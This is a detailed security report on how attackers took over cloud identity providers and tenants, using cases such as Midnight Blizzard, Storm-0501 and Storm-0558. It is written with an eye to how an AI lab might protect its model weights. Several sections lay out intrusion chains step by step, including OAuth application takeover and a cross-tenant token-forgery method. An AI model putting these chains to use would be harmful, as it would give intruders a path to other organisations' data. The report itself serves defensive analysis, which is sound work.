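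Bradbury listed four remedies in the root-cause report. Okta disabled the service account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its work laptops, and added monitoring to the support system. It also let customers bind administrators' sessions to a network, so that an administrator who changes networks has to sign in again. In late November, Okta announced that admin console sessions would by default end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity.

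Binding a session to a network is a good defence against these attacks, because the intruder used 1Password's session from a rented server and BeyondTrust's from an address linked to anonymising services, and neither was the administrator's usual connection. The time limits would have helped less. The intruder at BeyondTrust needed only 30 minutes, so the 12-hour limit would have made no difference, and the 15-minute limit would have helped only if the administrator had stopped working.

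By the time Okta closed the investigation, it had also added options to make administrator roles temporary and subject to approval, and to restrict the networks from which programs may use its API tokens. Customers could also require a fresh second factor for high-impact actions, which is particularly useful against session theft because a thief who has only a cookie cannot supply it.

McKinnon told investors that Okta had focused mostly on securing its product and needed to do more to secure its wider operations, including the applications it uses and its suppliers. He was right, since the intruder had entered through a support tool and an employee's browser. Okta delayed most of its planned product launches by about 90 days to work on security.

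Cloudflare released a free tool that removes sensitive content from HAR files before anyone shares them, according to Help Net Security's *1Password also affected by Okta Support System breach* (2023).

Attackers have continued to target support systems. In August 2025 thieves used credentials stolen from Salesloft, the maker of a website chatbot called Drift, to copy the text of support cases from Cloudflare and hundreds of other companies. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had used them. The thieves also tried a stolen token on Okta's customer records system. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. In 2023, according to Goodin, the service account lacked this type of restriction.

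### Did account separation fail?

The case shows that an intruder can gain administrator access to a customer's tenant without defeating the customer's passwords or second factors, and without breaching the provider's production service. At 1Password and BeyondTrust, the intruder then made changes that could have let them return after the stolen session ended. In the AI lab from the previous section, a stolen session from an administrator who can edit groups would have given an intruder access to all six AWS accounts.

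None of the three customers reported losing its production cloud accounts, but this does not show that account separation protected them. 1Password and BeyondTrust both removed the intruder early, and neither reported any attempt to enter a cloud account. 1Password's early detection was partly luck, since the intruder had requested a report that triggered an email. Canahuati also describes 1Password's Okta tenant as managing employee-facing applications, so its production accounts may not have trusted Okta at all. Cloudflare credits both its internal barriers and its quick response, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

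Three good outcomes are also weak evidence about the risk. Even if a hijacked administrator session led to the loss of production accounts half the time, three companies would all escape one time in eight. These three all sell security products, so they were probably better than most at noticing an intruder. The other two customers whose sessions were hijacked have not published what happened to them.

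The only cloud account known to have been breached at any of the three companies is the AWS environment that an intruder entered at Cloudflare in November. Separation between environments contained that intrusion, but the intruder's credential was only for that one environment. The intruder had also tried and failed to log in to Okta, so the episode doesn't show what someone with a working administrator session could have reached.

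## How did attackers cross from a test tenant into Microsoft's corporate tenant?

Separation contained an intruder in Cloudflare's AWS environment in November 2023, but it failed at Microsoft late that month. Russian state hackers guessed a password in a Microsoft test tenant, then took over an old test application that also had high privileges in the corporate tenant. They used the application to read senior executives' email.

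Microsoft runs Entra ID and has many tenants of its own on the service. The attackers got into a test tenant and used it to enter the corporate tenant. Microsoft found no evidence that they had broken into the systems that serve its customers, so this was a compromise of Microsoft's tenants rather than of the identity provider.

### From a guessed password to executives' email

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the attack on 19 January 2024, a week after detecting it. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, its name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Other security companies call the group APT29 or Cozy Bear. According to Microsoft's technical account of 25 January, the attack went as follows:

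1. The intruders found the password of an account in an old test tenant by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The account had no multifactor authentication.
2. From there they took over an old test OAuth application with "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". An OAuth application is a program registered with an identity provider that can hold permissions of its own and act without a user signing in.
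3. They created more OAuth applications, which they controlled.
4. They created a new user and used it to approve these applications in the corporate environment.
5. They used the old test application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which opens mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
6. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online and collected email.

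The intruders sprayed passwords slowly, making few attempts on a limited number of accounts, because repeated failures can lock an account. They also routed their traffic through many home internet connections. The addresses of these connections change constantly and also carry legitimate users' traffic, so searching for known bad addresses was useless. Microsoft's investigators instead found the attack in the logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read email.

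Microsoft cut off the intruders' access to the mailboxes on or about 13 January, according to its regulatory filing, more than six weeks after the attack began. The intruders had read a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leadership team members and cybersecurity and legal staff. At first they were looking for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard.

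### One application in two tenants

An application can work in many Entra tenants because Entra ID keeps two kinds of record for it, which Microsoft's developer documentation calls the application object and the service principal. The application has one application object, in the "home" tenant where the developer registered it. Every tenant that uses the application has a service principal, which is the application's local identity and determines what it may do there.

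In Microsoft's example, a company called Adatum makes a personnel program that two customers, Contoso and Fabrikam, want to use. When an administrator at each customer consents, Entra ID creates a service principal in that customer's tenant with the permissions the administrator granted. Contoso can give the program more access than Fabrikam does, and neither decision affects the other.

The program's credentials usually stay with the application object at Adatum. Microsoft's *Implement cross-tenant communication by using multitenant applications* explains how a supplier's program gets into a customer's systems. The supplier creates a secret in its own tenant, and the customer creates the service principal and assigns it a role. In Microsoft's example, the role gives access to a message queue in the customer's Azure subscription. The program presents its ID and secret to the customer's tenant,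 and Entra ID signs it in. Microsoft recommends this design because the supplier never has to share the secret.

The supplier decides who can act as the program, even though the customer decides what the program may do. The consultancy Compass Security explains in *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) that anyone who can add a secret to the application object can sign in as the program in every tenant where it has a service principal. The customer does not have to approve the new secret.

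Conditional Access, the Entra feature that sets conditions for signing in, does not cover applications from another tenant, so the customer cannot even restrict them to known IP addresses. According to Compass Security, this was still true in March 2026.

The trust runs in one direction. An attacker who controls Adatum's tenant can use whatever access Contoso gave the program, but controlling Contoso's tenant gives no access to Adatum's through this link. In the attack on Microsoft, the less protected test tenant held the program's credentials, as Adatum's does in the example, and the more valuable corporate tenant had granted the program access, as Contoso's did.

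### How much power the application had

Microsoft did not say what "elevated access" meant. Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, tried to work it out from the intruders' actions. In *Microsoft Breach* (2024), he concluded that the old application had given them "complete, unmitigated control of the Microsoft corporate tenant".

Robbins's argument starts from step 5, in which the old application gave the new ones access to mailboxes. In Entra ID, a program can grant that kind of permission only if it has one of three administrator roles (Global Administrator is the best known), the AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission, or a permission that lets it first give itself any administrator role. According to Robbins, any one of these five roles and permissions is enough to take over the whole tenant.

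Robbins thought the most likely permission was AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, which belongs to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Entra ID and Microsoft 365. A program with this permission can give itself any other Graph permission without the administrator approval that such permissions normally need.

*Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, a separate reconstruction by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the application had four powerful Graph permissions and that the intruders made their new user an administrator. The table compares Microsoft's account with the two reconstructions.

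| | Microsoft | Robbins | Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the intruders took over the old application | "Compromised" it | Added a credential to it | Added a credential to it |
| Where the application was registered | Not stated | Test tenant | Test tenant |
| Its rights in the corporate tenant | "Elevated access" | One right equivalent to Global Administrator | Four Graph permissions, including the right to assign administrator roles |
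| Where the intruders registered their own applications | Not stated | Unknown, and unimportant | Probably the test tenant |
| The new user's rights | Not stated | Ordinary rights could have been enough | Administrator |

Robbins and Wiz were both interpreting the same few sentences from Microsoft, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources. When Robbins gave an earlier version of his analysis to the technology news site The Stack, he called it speculative.

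Robbins's main conclusion is still probably right, because it holds under either reading of those sentences. If the old application granted the mailbox role itself, as Microsoft wrote, it needed one of the rights on his list. If a new administrator approved the role instead, as Wiz supposes, the application must have been able to create administrators, which also amounts to control of the tenant.

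Microsoft reported that the intruders created applications and a user and read some mailboxes. It did not report that they used that control to make anyone a Global Administrator, and neither reconstruction is evidence that they did.

### What else the intruders reached

In January, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the intruders had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In an update on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) said the intruders had used information from the stolen email to enter some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that they had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems.

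The stolen email contained various secrets, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft. The intruders were trying to use them, and in February they increased their password spraying as much as tenfold. Microsoft's amended filing warned that further unauthorised access might occur. The company was still trying to evict the hackers, according to Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024).

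As at Cloudflare, closing the first way in did not end the attack, because the intruders had already copied credentials that worked elsewhere. In *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (Smith, 2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that SVR hackers used to withdraw once discovered, but had now put in more resources and fought for control. He also apologised for this attack and for a separate Chinese one.

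The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, telling civilian federal agencies that Midnight Blizzard had stolen agency correspondence with Microsoft and that this posed a "grave and unacceptable risk". Every affected agency had to work out what its stolen emails contained. Agencies that knew or suspected that the emails had exposed login details for their accounts had to replace those details immediately and review the activity of those accounts by 30 April. CISA (2024) published the directive on 11 April, three days after agencies' first progress reports were due, and warned that the theft might also have affected other organisations.

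Two of the victims, the Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, later confirmed that Microsoft had notified them. The best-documented case is the Department of Veterans Affairs, described in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up in Russian-backed Microsoft hack* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024). The intruders found one set of the department's credentials in the stolen email and used it to enter a test environment in its Microsoft cloud account for one second. Officials thought the intruders were checking whether the credentials worked. The department found no loss of patient data and changed its login details across its Microsoft environments.

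The department's case is also the closest that any of these reports comes to describing a break-in to Azure subscriptions. Perez (2024), in *Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account*, identifies the platform as Azure Government, the version of Azure for US public bodies. But the intruders used a credential from an email to enter one test environment. They did not take over the department's identity provider or use it to move between subscriptions.

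Microsoft, CISA and the press have not reported that the intruders took over Azure subscriptions. The directive required agencies to secure their privileged Azure accounts, but this was a precaution against the use of stolen login details. If Robbins is right, the intruders could have made their new user a Global Administrator and used Azure's elevated access setting to control every subscription in the corporate tenant.

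Microsoft's statements don't rule it out either. In July 2024 the company again said it had no evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted, customer-facing systems", according to Government Technology. That wording does not cover subscriptions Microsoft uses internally, and in its March update Microsoft did not say which "internal systems" the intruders entered.

### The link between the tenants

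Microsoft said the attack was "not the result of a vulnerability" in its products. The evidence supports this, as nobody has reported a stolen signing key, a forged token or a flaw in Entra ID's software. Somebody with authority over the corporate tenant had earlier given the application its rights, and Entra ID let the intruders use them.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called the word "legacy" a "dodge" in comments quoted by The Stack, because the test tenant had been able to reach production systems until a few weeks earlier. He also argued that Entra ID is too complex for administrators to see which systems depend on which. Stamos worked for SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft in security, but Robbins's advice to administrators supports his point about complexity. In February 2024, the pages that listed a tenant's applications showed neither the name of a Graph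 permission nor the tenant an application came from. Robbins told readers to find both with their browser's developer tools or to write a script.

Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the attackers from signing in with the guessed password, and Microsoft says its current policies would require it on a new test tenant. But the link between the tenants would have remained, and another attacker could have used it after stealing a test administrator's session token or finding the application's secret in old code. Removing the application's rights in the corporate tenant would have closed all of these routes to executives' email, even if the test tenant had stayed as badly protected as it was.

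Links of this kind are common. Compass Security finds applications from other tenants in the vast majority of the Entra tenants it reviews, though it gives no figures and its clients may not be typical. Most of these applications have no administrator role, but many have extensive permissions to read or change data. Some need this access. Robbins mentions that Okta has an application that legitimately uses the most powerful permissions. A company that connects Okta to Entra ID may therefore have a link like Microsoft's for a good reason, and has to rely on Okta to protect the application's credentials.

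Other attackers use the same method. Microsoft (2025) reported that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, added its own passwords to applications that victims had already approved and used them to steal email. The group also compromised applications that work in several tenants, which may have let it move from one victim to another.

Microsoft had removed 730,000 unused applications by September 2024, according to its *Securing our future* (2024), and a total of 6.3 million tenants by its April 2025 progress report.

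Microsoft's test and corporate systems already had separate tenants, and that did not stop the attack. An AI lab could also separate its tenants and still leave a path between them. Suppose it keeps its model weights in a separate Azure tenant, where staff sign in with separate accounts. An engineer then registers a deployment program in the corporate tenant, and an administrator of the weight tenant gives it the right to manage everything there. Anyone who takes over the corporate tenant can now add a secret to the program and use it to reach the weights, without signing in as any of the weight tenant's users. If the lab registers the program in the weight tenant instead, an administrator of the corporate tenant has no application object to add a secret to.

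## Have attackers used a customer's identity provider to take over its cloud accounts?

Yes. In the most complete public case, which Microsoft described in August 2025, a criminal group took over a Global Administrator account at a large company and then every Azure subscription in that tenant. In a second case, from 2026, attackers reached production systems in Azure through ordinary employees' accounts. In other campaigns, the attackers got only as far as email and files, or the public reports don't show how far they got.

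The table lists six cases. Only in the first two do public reports describe theft from cloud infrastructure, meaning servers, databases and storage.

| Case | First foothold | Power gained in the victim's tenant | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0501 (reported August 2025) | Not published | Global Administrator | All Azure subscriptions in one tenant |
| Storm-2949 (reported May 2026) | Employees approved fraudulent password resets | Several users' own access, including strong Azure roles | Production systems at one organisation |
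| Okta help-desk attacks (summer 2023) | Calls to IT help desks | Super Administrator | Other employees' applications; no count of victims |
| Passkey calls (since May 2026) | Calls and texts to employees' own phones | The employee's own access | Files and email; no count of victims |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup (October 2026) | A supplier's application credential | The application's permissions | 162 tenants at first count, later nearly 1,000 |
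| Stolen application secrets (November 2026) | A stockpile of secrets | The applications' permissions | 27 organisations |

### Storm-0501: every subscription in a tenant

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a group that has attacked US school districts and healthcare organisations for money. It used to encrypt victims' computers and demand payment for the decryption key. According to Microsoft (2025), it now prefers to copy a victim's cloud data, destroy the originals and the backups, and then demand a ransom.

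The victim had several subsidiaries, each with its own Active Directory domain, the directory of users and computers on an office network. Subsidiaries also had separate cloud tenants. But the domains trusted one another, and a program called Entra Connect Sync copied users from the domains into the tenants. Microsoft's account starts when the group already had administrator rights in one domain, so the first foothold is unknown. From there the attack went as follows:

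1. The group took over a server running Entra Connect Sync and used its synchronisation account to list the users, roles and Azure resources in the first tenant.
2. It tried to sign in as several privileged users. It apparently had their passwords, but multifactor authentication and the tenant's sign-in conditions blocked it.
3. It moved through the connected domains to a second synchronisation server, which served a different tenant, and listed the users and resources there.
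4. In this tenant it found a Global Administrator account that belonged to no particular person. The account came from Active Directory, and nobody had registered a second factor for it.
5. The group reset the account's password in Active Directory, and the synchronisation server passed the change on to Entra ID.
6. When the group signed in, Entra ID prompted it to register a second factor, so it registered its own.
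7. The Azure portal accepted the account only from a device joined to both Active Directory and Entra ID. After failing from several company machines, the group found a server that qualified.
8. It used Azure's elevated access setting to gain the right to assign roles in every subscription, then made itself Owner of all of them.

The group also registered its own tenant as a trusted identity provider, which let it sign in as almost any user. Intruders had used much the same method against Okta customers two years earlier.

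The group then opened the company's storage accounts to the internet, took their access keys and copied the data out. Next it deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots and backups. Some deletions failed because the company had set resource locks and immutability policies, which stop people from deleting or changing stored data. The group removed many of these protections and continued deleting. It tried to encrypt what was left with a new key and then deleted the key, but Azure lets customers recover a deleted key for 90 days by default. It then sent its ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

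Multifactor authentication stopped the group in the first tenant, but a single account without it was enough to let the group into the second. The device rule only delayed the group, because it already controlled much of the company's network and could keep trying machines until one worked.

Using separate tenants did not contain the attack either. The group didn't need a direct link between the two tenants because it could reach the second through the office network that supplied users to both. An organisation has the same problem if it separates a sensitive tenant but fills it with users from the Active Directory that its other tenants use.

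Locks and immutability policies stopped the group from deleting some of the data, but the group had already copied it. These protections help a company that fears losing its records, but they would not stop someone from copying an AI lab's model weights.

### Storm-2949: production without an administrator role

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on another organisation by a group it calls Storm-2949. The group started Microsoft's self-service password reset for chosen employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, and persuaded them to approve the prompts on their phones. Microsoft thinks the callers probably posed as IT support. After an employee approved the prompts, the group set a new password, removed the employee's authentication methods and enrolled its own device, which locked the employee out.

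The group used the same trick on several people. It also tried to add a credential to one of the tenant's applications so that it could get back in without using their accounts, but the account it was using lacked the necessary permission. Some of the employees already had privileged roles in several Azure subscriptions, so the group didn't need to become a Global Administrator, and Microsoft does not report that it did.

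The group's main target was a production web application containing sensitive data. Its first attempts failed, probably because of network restrictions. It broke into several related applications, found nothing it wanted, and turned to the organisation's key vaults, where Azure customers store passwords and encryption keys. One of the stolen accounts had the Owner role on one vault. Within four minutes the group had changed that vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included a login for the main application. The group got into the application, changed its password and began copying data.

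The group used its Azure roles to change a database's firewall, then used other secrets from the vault to access the database. It also copied large amounts of data from storage accounts over several days.

The group compromised a series of sessions, and narrower roles for the employees would have limited the damage. Narrow permissions did help in places. The group took control of a virtual machine and tried to read the vault with the machine's own identity, but that identity had no access. The Owner role on the vault undid much of this benefit. The network restrictions around the main application were of little use once an employee's sign-in could open the vault that held the application's credentials.

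### The help-desk attacks on Okta customers

Attackers gained more power over the identity provider in the summer of 2023, but much less is public about how they used it. Callers asked IT help desks at US companies to reset all second factors for highly privileged Okta users. The Hacker News' *Super Administrator Privileges* (2023) dates the campaign to between 29 July and 19 August and says Okta did not identify the attackers.

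Some calls to the help desk worked, and the intruders used the Super Administrator accounts to impersonate other employees. According to Security Affairs' *Social engineering attacks target Okta customers to achieve a highly privileged role*, they connected through anonymising proxies, from devices and IP addresses new to the account. These warning signs are useful, but they appear only after a caller has fooled the help desk.

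Okta reported that customers had seen a consistent pattern of calls, but it did not say how many attacks succeeded or which applications the intruders opened. AWS accounts may have been among those applications, but nobody outside Okta and the affected companies can tell.

The casino company MGM is the best-known name linked to the technique. The security company Expel says in *Okta cross-tenant impersonation* that attackers used it to deploy ransomware against MGM. Expel was explaining how to detect the technique, not reporting its own investigation, so the post is reasonable evidence that the attack involved Okta but weak evidence about MGM's cloud accounts. Caesars, another casino company that hackers attacked around the same time, is often mentioned with MGM, but that doesn't establish what the intruders controlled there. Neither attack is a proven takeover of cloud accounts.

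### Campaigns that took email and files

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a wave of intrusions that had begun in May. The attacker calls or texts an employee's personal phone, claims to be from the IT help desk and insists that the employee immediately update a passkey, which is a phishing-resistant login stored on a device. The passkey is usually a pretext. The employee either signs in through a fake page that copies the session token, or enters a code on Microsoft's real page, which gives the attacker's program its own token.

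The attackers then register their own second factor, use automated requests to map the directory, and download documents from SharePoint and OneDrive. Sometimes they also take email. They generally take fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, which looks more like normal work, and continue for hours or days.

In one intrusion, the attacker had a working session within a minute and was listing the employee's applications a minute later. After 14 minutes, the attacker had signed in to a portal for internal applications and virtual desktops, though Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker opened any of them. Such a portal could lead to cloud infrastructure, so these attackers may have wanted only "email and files" but been able to reach more.

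#### One supplier, hundreds of tenants

The attack with the widest reach came in October 2026, when an attacker used the credential of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup application to sign in to customers' tenants. The attack did not involve employees. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' IT. Cloud Backup copies customers' Microsoft 365 data, so it can read their mailboxes and files, and it can also write to them to restore lost data. Midnight Blizzard had crossed between two of Microsoft's tenants through the same kind of link, but ConnectWise's application had such a link in every customer's tenant.

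IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports findings from the security company Huntress. Over about two hours and twenty minutes on 15 October, the attacker requested access tokens for one tenant after another, a few seconds apart. The requests involved no user, device or second factor, so a customer's rules for its own staff made no difference. In one tenant, a different ConnectWise application raised its own privileges, which extended the danger there beyond what a backup program can read.

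Huntress had confirmed sign-ins to 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* (Fernando, 2026) gives a later Huntress count of 173. Security Buzz reports a much higher number in the title of its article, *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). These counts need not conflict, because Huntress presumably sees only the tenants it monitors.

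ConnectWise took its Cloud Backup, SaaS Security and Cloud Management services offline. On 19 October it was still investigating whether the attackers had full access to clients' environments (Palmer, 2026, *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*). Its technology chief, David Raissipour, said the same day that the company had seen no suspicious activity for more than 24 hours (Haranas, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*). The shutdown therefore seems to have worked, but only after the attackers had gone through the list of tenants.

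ConnectWise said it had observed "no successful threat activity" in its own environments (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). This is hard to reconcile with the type of credential the attacker obtained. Huntress said that suppliers keep this type in their own tenant and that nothing a customer did could have produced it. The attacker must have obtained it from ConnectWise or from somewhere ConnectWise had put it.

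Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it says used ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that carry out attacks. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that Huntress' own data is consistent with this, and describes a human operator directing scripted tools. The AI agent made the attack faster, but the attackers got access through the permissions that customers had given the application.

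#### A stockpile of application secrets

A similar campaign became public on 4 November. Jones (2026) reports in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* that the security company Todyl was tracking a lone hacker with a collection of stolen application secrets. The hacker tried to sign in as 45 applications registered at about 18 organisations and succeeded with at least 33. This gave the hacker access to 27 organisations, including clients of managed service providers in energy, government, food and transport.

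The hacker signed in to both Azure and Microsoft 365 environments, but Todyl described the theft of 81 files and about 2,300 mailbox items. That averages three files per organisation, so the hacker may still have been looking for something worth taking. The campaign was still running when Todyl published its findings. The sign-ins came in bursts of 24 within ten seconds, too fast for a security team to react between one organisation and the next.

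Todyl believes the hacker had collected the secrets before November. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published a day after Jones's article, describes one way to do this. Attackers used ARTEX to search the code-hosting site GitHub for application secrets, and AI agents then used those secrets inside the victims' tenants. Neither report establishes that the hacker Todyl describes got the secrets this way.

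### What the public record leaves out

All six cases became public mainly through security or identity companies, and no victim has published a full account of its own. Most victims have little to gain from explaining how an intruder gained Global Administrator access. The three security companies that published reports on Okta's 2023 support-system breach were unusual, and they had reputations to protect.

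The companies that do publish choose which attacks to describe, and they have products to sell. Microsoft says Storm-0501's victim had Microsoft Defender for Endpoint in only one tenant, and it credits Defender's alerts with helping analysts reconstruct the Storm-2949 attack. There is no particular reason to doubt the steps Microsoft lists, many of which correspond to named Azure operations. But Microsoft sees Azure far better than AWS or Google Cloud, which may be why both confirmed infrastructure cases are on Azure. The closest equivalent for AWS comes from its incident responders, who mentioned intruders spreading from account to account but named no victims.

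Each company also sees only part of an attack. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* examined a similar passkey lure in 2026, but Okta had not observed it compromising Microsoft accounts. The phishing kit could not handle organisations that sign in to Microsoft through another provider, such as Okta. Its victims are therefore much more likely to be found among Microsoft's customers than among Okta's.

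The evidence also doesn't show how often a compromised identity provider leads to the loss of cloud accounts. Calculating that rate would require counting the compromises that went no further, and nobody publishes that number. In October 2026, Okta released data on how common different kinds of account takeover are (Geller, 2026, *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says*). Such data help a company decide which entry route to close first, but they don't show what intruders reached afterwards.

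Okta probably knows more than it has made public. Its security chief, David Bradbury, told The Record that the company had analysed the incidents targeting its customers over a couple of years, and that ending a session when its IP address changes would have affected almost all of them. Outsiders can't check this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the help-desk attacks. In those, the intruder starts a new session from their own address and doesn't need to move a stolen one, although an anonymising proxy might change the address partway through.

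The most serious gap concerns attackers who want to stay hidden. Storm-0501 deleted its victim's data and then sent a ransom demand, so the victim was bound to find out. A spy who followed the same eight steps to copy one file from a storage account would have had no reason to delete data or demand a ransom, and the victim might never have found out.

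## Can a flaw at the provider defeat customers who keep separate tenants?

A second tenant can keep out an intruder who controls the first, as long as no application, shared directory or administrator connects the two. But it may not help when the provider's own service fails, because the provider's keys and software separate one tenant from another. In 2023, Chinese spies used a single stolen Microsoft key to read mailboxes at 22 organisations. In 2025, a researcher found a flaw that would have let an attacker act as an administrator in almost any Entra tenant, but Microsoft fixed it and found no sign that anyone had used it.

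### A stolen key and a missing check

The fullest account of the 2023 attack is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together US officials and private-sector experts, and Microsoft cooperated with its review. The attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, were an espionage group linked to the Chinese government.

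Microsoft has one sign-in system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and another, Entra ID, for organisations. Each has its own signing keys. Replacing the keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. Microsoft had automated this in Entra ID but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. As a result, a consumer key from 2016, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked in 2023. The responsible teams received no automatic alert about the key's age.

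The key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. Customers had asked for a single place where programs could look up the current keys for both the consumer and organisational systems. When Microsoft provided one, it did not adequately update the software libraries that programs used to tell the two sets of keys apart, so Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for access to organisations' mailboxes.

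Anyone holding the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Storm-0558 used it selectively in May and June 2023, breaking into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

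The victims' passwords and second factors did not protect them, because the group forged the tokens that a successful login would have produced. Keeping the most sensitive mailboxes in a second tenant would not have helped either, because the group could have used the same key to forge tokens for that tenant.

It is less clear what else the key could have opened. Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group had used it only on Exchange Online, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could also have worked on other applications that trusted consumer tokens, by design or by mistake. The board does not report that the group entered any Azure subscriptions. The attack therefore proves that spies have crossed tenant boundaries through the provider's own service to take email.

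### How the key got out

By the end of the board's review in March 2024, Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

In September 2023, Microsoft publicly named the most probable source as a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft said the dump had carried the key out of the secure signing system and onto its corporate network, where the group could reach it. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct its public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

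Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. When Microsoft gave the engineer access to its network, the group copied a session token and signed in as the engineer. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence.

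The board also could not establish whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys in the summer of 2023, which should have made any earlier copies useless. But without knowing how the first key was taken, nobody can rule out the new ones being taken the same way.

### What the victims could see

The State Department noticed the attack before Microsoft did. The department's premium licence included a log of access to individual emails, and its security team had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries. The department detected odd activity on 15 June 2023 and contacted Microsoft the next day.

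Few if any of the other victims had the same licence. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the attack and at first dated the theft there to 21 June. Later logs showed that the group had got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce, but it recorded only new activity, so the department could not fully investigate what had already happened. In Britain, investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's initial advice led them to suspect the intruders were stealing tokens from phones.

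Better logs would have helped more victims notice the attack, but only Microsoft could revoke the key. The board recommended that cloud providers give customers a log of all access to their data at no extra charge and keep it for at least six months.

### The flaw that opened almost every tenant

*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes CVE-2025-55241, a flaw that could have done far more damage. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found it while preparing conference talks about Exchange. Nobody is known to have used it in an attack.

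When Exchange Online needs data from another Microsoft service on a user's behalf, it can request an "Actor token", which Microsoft had not documented. Exchange then wraps the token in a statement that names the user. Entra ID signs the token, but nobody signs the statement around it, so anyone who holds the token can write in any user's identifier. The token works for 24 hours.

An administrator of any tenant could obtain such a token by adding a credential to Exchange's service principal in that tenant. This should have let them impersonate only users in their own tenant. But an old interface to the directory, the Azure AD Graph API, did not properly check which tenant the Actor token came from. Mollema changed the tenant number in the outer statement, expecting the interface to reject the request. Instead, it returned an error saying that the user did not exist. When Mollema supplied the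 identifier of a real user in the other tenant, which was also a test tenant, the interface returned the data.

An attacker could have taken over a stranger's tenant as follows:

1. Look up the target's tenant number, which anyone can find from its domain name.
2. Find the internal identifier of any ordinary user in that tenant.
3. Impersonate that user and list the Global Administrators.
4. Impersonate a Global Administrator.
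5. Create a new administrator account, or add a credential to an existing application, and sign in normally.

The second step was feasible because Entra ID assigned these identifiers in sequence. Mollema estimated that guessing a valid one would take minutes to hours. Reading the identifiers of guest users was faster, because a tenant that invites a guest stores the identifier from the guest's home tenant. An attacker could use that identifier to enter the home tenant, read the guest list there and repeat the process. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first compromised, since customers often invite its consultants as guests.

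Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. Mollema tested the individual steps only in test tenants and did not try the whole chain.

As a Global Administrator, the attacker could have taken over the tenant's Azure subscriptions as well as its directory. Mollema notes that an administrator account created this way could also sign in to outside applications connected to the tenant. If a company's AWS accounts trusted Entra ID, the attacker could have entered those too.

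#### No setting would have stopped it

Customers could not have protected themselves, because Actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access and nobody could revoke one before it expired. A second tenant with no guest accounts would have been harder to reach by that route, but an attacker could still have got in by guessing identifiers.

An attacker who only read the directory would have left no log entry in the victim's tenant. Changes usually did leave an entry, which paired the impersonated Global Administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". Mollema published a search query for this mismatch, so customers who had kept their logs could look for past changes.

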